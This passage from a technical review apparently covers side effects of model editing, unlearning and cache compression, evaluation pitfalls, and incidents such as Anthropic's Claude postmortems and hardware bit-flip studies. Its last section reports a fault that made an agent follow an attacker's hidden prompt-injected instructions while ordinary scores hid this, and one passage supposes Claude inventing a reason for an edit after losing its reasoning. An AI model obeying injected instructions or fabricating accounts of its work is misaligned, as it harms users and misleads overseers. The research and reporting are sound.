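Ko and colleagues searched for the worst failures. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for typical differences in free-form answers without deciding in advance what might have changed. Their method has four steps:

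1. Group prompts by topic and collect replies to each prompt from both models.
2. Show a language model 20 pairs of replies from one group and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give a second language model this description and a new reply without revealing which model wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the reply fits each side of the description.
4. Keep the descriptions whose scores distinguish the two models significantly better than chance, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

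Testing descriptions on new replies guards against accepting a persuasive story based on a few examples. Pope and colleagues first checked the method on known changes by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, the method identified the persona from at least one group of prompts that weren't about it.

They then compared three modified models with their originals. One had been changed broadly, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a large collection of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The other two had undergone narrower interventions. They were Llama-3-8B after ten factual edits with ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting a weight matrix, and the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich made from Llama-2-7B. The table gives averages over three runs for these last two models. Each AUC measures how well the confirmed descriptions distinguished the original's replies from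 the modified model's.

| Prompts | Edited model, confirmed descriptions | AUC | Unlearned model, confirmed descriptions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0 of 135 | None |
| Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 10 of 50 | 0.59 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 |

The edited model often drifted towards writing about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, possibly because one of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. In one group of prompts, the original model wrote biographies of entertainers that contained minor errors, while the edited model routinely described the same people as political figures. These fluent errors affected subjects that the edits weren't meant to change, and they probably came from the inserted material rather than from the original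 model's next most likely answers. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality statements showed almost no change.

The effects in the Harry Potter model were much smaller. When completing Wikipedia sentences, the model more often left blanks, repeated the prompt, gave vague replies or assigned people the wrong roles. Its side effects therefore included partial answers as well as wrong ones. The descriptions of these effects had an average AUC of 0.59, which is not far above chance, and the strongest reached 0.644.

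The zero for personality statements suggests that unlearning had no large effect there, and it is reassuring that the method didn't produce false differences. But the test could miss small effects, because with 400 judgements per description, a single real difference among the 135 would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass.

The audit provides limited evidence about wrong answers. The scoring model predicted the source of each reply without checking facts against a reference, so "more errors" is a statistically useful description for telling the models apart, not a measured error rate. Both models also sampled their replies at random, so a change in one name doesn't show that the intervention lowered the original name's rank. Pope and colleagues warn that the method can also miss rare failures. Their audit looks for common changes, so it complements Ko and colleagues' search, which looks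 for severe ones.

### Similar text that doesn't work

Many studies grade answers with F1, a score based on the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*", the false sentence "Alfred Russel Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*" shares five words with it and scores 0.67, while the correct reply "Darwin" shares one and scores 0.25.

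In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used KVzip to compress the key-value cache of Qwen3-Coder-30B to a quarter of its size, and compared F1 with tests of whether the output worked. On both coding and tool-use tasks, F1 stayed above 75% of its level with the full cache. But the share of code changes in a valid format fell almost to zero, and the share of tool requests with every name and argument correct fell below 10%.

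These functional tests detect different kinds of failure. A program will usually reject a code change in an invalid format, so the user sees the failure. But a tool request with the wrong date can run normally and book the wrong flight. A format check would miss this error, but comparing every argument with the correct request would catch it.

Small changes in probability can accumulate into such failures over a long output. Yao and colleagues found that compression typically reduced the probability of each token the full-cache model had chosen by about 2%. Over 250 tokens, the total difference in log-probability was about 6, which made the whole text roughly 400 times less likely. A different text can still be correct, but one wrong character can break a program. A test that compares only the first token or short answers would miss much of this effect.

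VeriCache uses the paired comparison to correct the output. The model drafts text with the compressed cache, then checks the draft with the full cache. At the first token where the two disagree, the system substitutes the full-cache choice and continues. Each check typically accepted 25 to 40 tokens, which let the system produce up to four times as much text as ordinary full-cache processing in the same time. Apart from small hardware effects, the output is the same as with the full cache. This works for compression because the goal is to reproduce the original, but it wouldn't work for unlearning, where the original's answer may be what the developer wants to remove.

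Exact grading can mislead as well. Singh graded the same model outputs with a different rule for finding the final answer, and reported accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Results also depend on the reference used for grading. In the cache editing experiments by Zhou and colleagues, grading against the source showed a loss of complete answers that grading against short references had missed.

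Tests should count refusals separately, because grading them as "wrong" groups warnings with convincing mistakes. The 60 losses in the worked example could be 60 refusals or 60 wrong names. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately on both forgotten and neighbouring questions shows whether an intervention made the model admit ignorance only where the developer intended.

### Finding the cause of a changed answer

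A paired comparison shows that an answer changed, but finding out why takes further tests. A researcher can plant an invented fact, such as an order number, to know exactly where the model could have learned it. Changing the fact between runs shows whether an answer is stale, as in the Huxley example. Moving the fact outside the edited text, as in the cache editing experiments, also checks whether the model can still recall facts in general. But the model has learned few competing answers for an invented order number, so it may give substitute answers at a different rate than it would for well-known facts.

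Asking related questions helps researchers locate the damage from an intervention. After trying to remove the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, a researcher could ask the model where Jordan was born and which sport David Beckham played. A wrong birthplace would suggest damage to other information about Jordan, while a wrong sport for Beckham would suggest damage to how the model answers questions about sports. Correct answers to both would be evidence that the intervention was narrow.

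Random interventions of the same size test whether the target mattered, as in the aphasia study. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared several kinds of compression with random noise added to the weights. For the same overall change in the predictions, each kind moved the gap between the top two tokens 0.92 to 1.01 times as much as the noise did. Compression therefore seems to disturb close decisions in much the same way as random noise.

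A rank readout tests the next-best-guess claim directly by checking where the original model ranked the modified model's new answer. Both models must have the same text up to the answer, because once they write different words, their later predictions are based on different prompts.

Felicio used this set-up on 802 compressed or randomly disturbed versions of 19 models, and summarised the change in each prediction as

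TV = ½ × Σ |p(i) − p′(i)|

where p(i) and p′(i) are the original and modified probabilities of token i. Averaged over many positions, this total variation was close to the share of positions where the top token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the share and the total variation. Developers can therefore use total variation to estimate how many token choices changed, but it doesn't show how much those changes matter. At nearly the same rate of changed tokens, one pruning method cost Gemma-3-4B 33.3 percentage points on arithmetic problems, while another improved its score by 4.8.

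Felicio also found that, as the disturbance grew, cases where a token from outside the original top two became the top choice increased faster than swaps between the top two. The original runner-up is therefore a better prediction of the new top token after a slight disturbance than after a strong one. These experiments compressed or disturbed models in general ways and did not remove particular facts, so researchers still need to take the same measurements for targeted ablation, unlearning, steering and cache edits.

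The table lists tests that can identify each of the six outcomes. Repeat runs of both models and random interventions of equal size are useful for all of them.

| Outcome | Tests that catch it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute answer | Paired comparison with known correct answers, exact checks of code or tool requests, and a rank readout to see whether it was the runner-up | Average accuracy, word overlap, fluency checks, and searches that reward only gibberish |
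| Stale answer | Planted facts that change between runs, and the probability of the removed answer | Fluency checks, and benchmarks about other material |
| Correct answer by another route | Switching off possible backups as well, and planting a fact in only one place | Any test that looks only at the final answer |
| Vague or partial answer | Grading against the source for completeness | Lenient grading, short references, and scores that compare only the old and new answers |
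| Refusal | Separate counts on forgotten and neighbouring questions | Scores that treat refusals and wrong answers alike |
| Degenerate text | Reading full replies, repetition checks, and adaptive searches with open-ended questions | Multiple-choice tests that use only letter probabilities, and similarity scores with no category for broken text |

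## Reports from systems in use

A developer can run a paired comparison only after learning that something has changed. Companies that offer language models to the public sometimes alter a model's computation without knowing it, through a bug or a wrong setting. Their incident reports give some idea of how long such faults last and who notices them.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

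| What went wrong | Requests affected | What users saw | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers | 5 August to 4 September |
| A faulty setting gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit the context | No figure published | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious syntax errors in code | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
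| A compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the most probable tokens | No figure published | Worse answers | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The 0.8% understates how many people the routing fault reached. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers or say whether the answers were wrong, vague or incomplete.

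Only the second fault produced text that any reader would recognise as broken, and it also lasted the shortest time. This is consistent with visible faults being fixed sooner, but three faults are too few to establish a pattern. The routing fault would also have been hard to find whatever its symptoms, because for most of August it affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests.

### Losing the most probable token

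The compiler fault closely resembles the idealised case where an intervention removes one token and leaves the rest unchanged. Claude normally samples from a short list of the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The model is too large for one chip, so the program has to sort probabilities spread across many chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, even when the program should always have chosen it. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, which caused the correct one to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

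In August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome.

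If a program drops only the most probable token and then picks the most probable of the rest, it outputs the second most probable token. The 2024 bug should therefore have produced the model's literal next-best guess, although Anthropic gives no examples of the resulting text. The approximate method's errors in 2025 did not necessarily follow the model's original ranking.

Neither bug was strictly an internal intervention, just as changing a logit before sampling isn't. The fact was still in the model, which could output it a sentence later. Also, most tokens aren't names, so losing the most likely token would often change only the wording.

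### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault started. On 9 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page on its status site, that it had resolved two faults and that detailed user reports had helped isolate them. Three days later, it added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3.

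Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that grades only the final answer can miss them. The routing fault must also have been hard to detect because it affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. If testers had sent 100 independent requests through the same system, there would have been a 45% chance that none reached a wrong server.

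Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent many more conversations to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

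Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. This should catch stray Thai letters if they appear again, but it can't catch a wrong name in a normal sentence. The company also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service, which is more likely to expose a routing fault.

### A coding assistant that lost its reasoning

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a 2026 bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it edited a file or ran a command.

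On 26 March, Anthropic started clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but it did so on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program also cleared the reasoning behind the current step.

Users reported that Claude was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored cache, so the system had to process them again.

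The bug changed the text given to the model, so it was more like deleting a record and recomputing the rest than like masking cache entries. The conversation kept the model's past actions but not the reasons for them. Anthropic doesn't say how Claude replied when users asked why it had made a particular edit. Claude might have warned them by admitting that it no longer knew, or it might have invented a new reason in place of the missing one.

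The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after it began. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code changes along with the related code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

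Two other changes made the complaints harder to interpret. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort. From 16 to 20 April, its system prompt included an instruction to keep replies short, which had passed weeks of internal testing. Broader testing later found that this instruction lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. A user who found Claude less capable in early April could have been affected by the lower effort, the deleted reasoning or both. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

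### What reaches an incident report

Anthropic published no comparison of the same conversations on faulty and working systems. We know roughly how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how many answers were wrong as a result. The faults also didn't remove a chosen fact, so there was no particular wrong answer to look for.

Complaints are also a biased sample. Someone who believes a convincing wrong answer has no reason to report it, so these errors look rarer than they are. But a fault that fills every reply with nonsense may be fixed within an hour and never be reported publicly, so published incidents may overrepresent subtle faults. Users who hear about a problem may also blame it for mistakes the model would have made anyway.

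*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from the public bug trackers of five programs that run language models. About 65% were crashes, 13% produced unexpected output and 1% were internal errors that raised no warning. Of 102 bugs that affected the generated text, 36% produced garbled characters, 20% produced meaningless text and 13% caused repetition. The classification had no category for fluent wrong answers.

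*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs that lower the quality of replies without causing an error message. The researchers searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", and studied 70 resolved cases. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was valid-looking text with lower benchmark scores. The earlier survey included crashes during installation, so the two findings don't conflict. The *Ekka* result suggests that plausible but worse text is common once crashes are excluded. The researchers also counted gibberish as a silent error, because the software reported no error.

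A bug in vLLM's sliding-window attention, which restricts some layers to recent tokens, cut Gemma 3's score on a test of everyday reasoning by nearly 30%. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. When asked for the total of a food order, the affected model correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits. It then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100 instead of $29. The sentences were fluent, but a reader could have found the mistake by checking the sum against the lines above it, without knowing the right answer.

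In about half of the 70 cases, developers had compared the faulty program with another one. Gu and colleagues automated this paired comparison for activations as well as answers. For each component they calculate

R = ‖X(target) − Y‖ / (‖X(reference) − Y‖ + ε)

where X(target) is the component's output in the suspect program, X(reference) is its output in a trusted one, Y is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the suspect program's error is about as large as ordinary rounding error. The first component after which the ratio stays high is the likely source of the bug. On a set of real cases, the system identified the cause on its first attempt 80% of the time. It also diagnosed four new faults, which the programs' developers confirmed.

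### Hardware errors without a crash

Hardware can alter a model's computation too. Radiation, unstable voltage or an ageing chip can flip a stored bit. If this makes a calculation wrong and nothing signals an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such errors are relatively infrequent but can get past memory's error-correcting codes. During training, according to *TrainSDC* (2026), the damage may appear later as a jump in the loss, or remain hidden and leave a worse model.

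The engineering term "silent corruption" is broader than "silent error" as used for answers. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, apply it to any change in the output tokens, from a harmless synonym to gibberish, as long as the program keeps running and gives no warning.

Researchers usually study these errors by flipping bits on purpose, so they can compare the results with fault-free runs, which incident reports lack. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on which bit they flipped. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, one model scored 62.8% when the flip hit the bit with the greatest effect on a number's size, and at least 80% when it hit any other. Flips in the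 key-value cache lowered accuracy on science questions by less than one point, far less than many of the deliberate cache edits, which changed many more numbers.

Huang and colleagues also tested a check in which the program generates the first token twice and starts again if the two versions differ. It caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts used the same damaged data and could produce the same wrong token.

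The mix of failures depends on how many bits flip. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, tested models on competition mathematics and programming, with error rates from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. Most failures at low rates were grammatical text with faulty reasoning, while at high rates the models produced malformed tokens. The change was abrupt in programming, where every failure above one flip in a billion bits involved malformed tokens. This agrees with the earlier prediction that it takes a larger disturbance to produce broken text than a plausible mistake.

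Some of the coherent mistakes at the lowest flip rates may be ones the model would have made anyway. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so at one flip per trillion bits, about nine runs in ten would contain no flip at all.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in a single weight of models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Many failures were obvious. On the AgentDojo test, Qwen3.6-27B repeated one token up to the length limit in 11.3% of the faulty runs and never recovered. When it sent a tool a malformed request, it still finished the task correctly 24.4% of the time, because it could detect the failure and retry.

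Other faulty runs had no such cue. The examples include a misread number and an unjustified change to a transaction, both in correctly formatted requests that the software would carry out. Rubey and colleagues don't report how common these errors were.

They also took one fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey an attacker's hidden instruction, and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%. The researchers had picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, and random faults in general barely changed the attack rate. But the damaged model's score on its ordinary tasks rose from 56% to 58%, so a developer who checked only those tasks would have seen a slight improvement.
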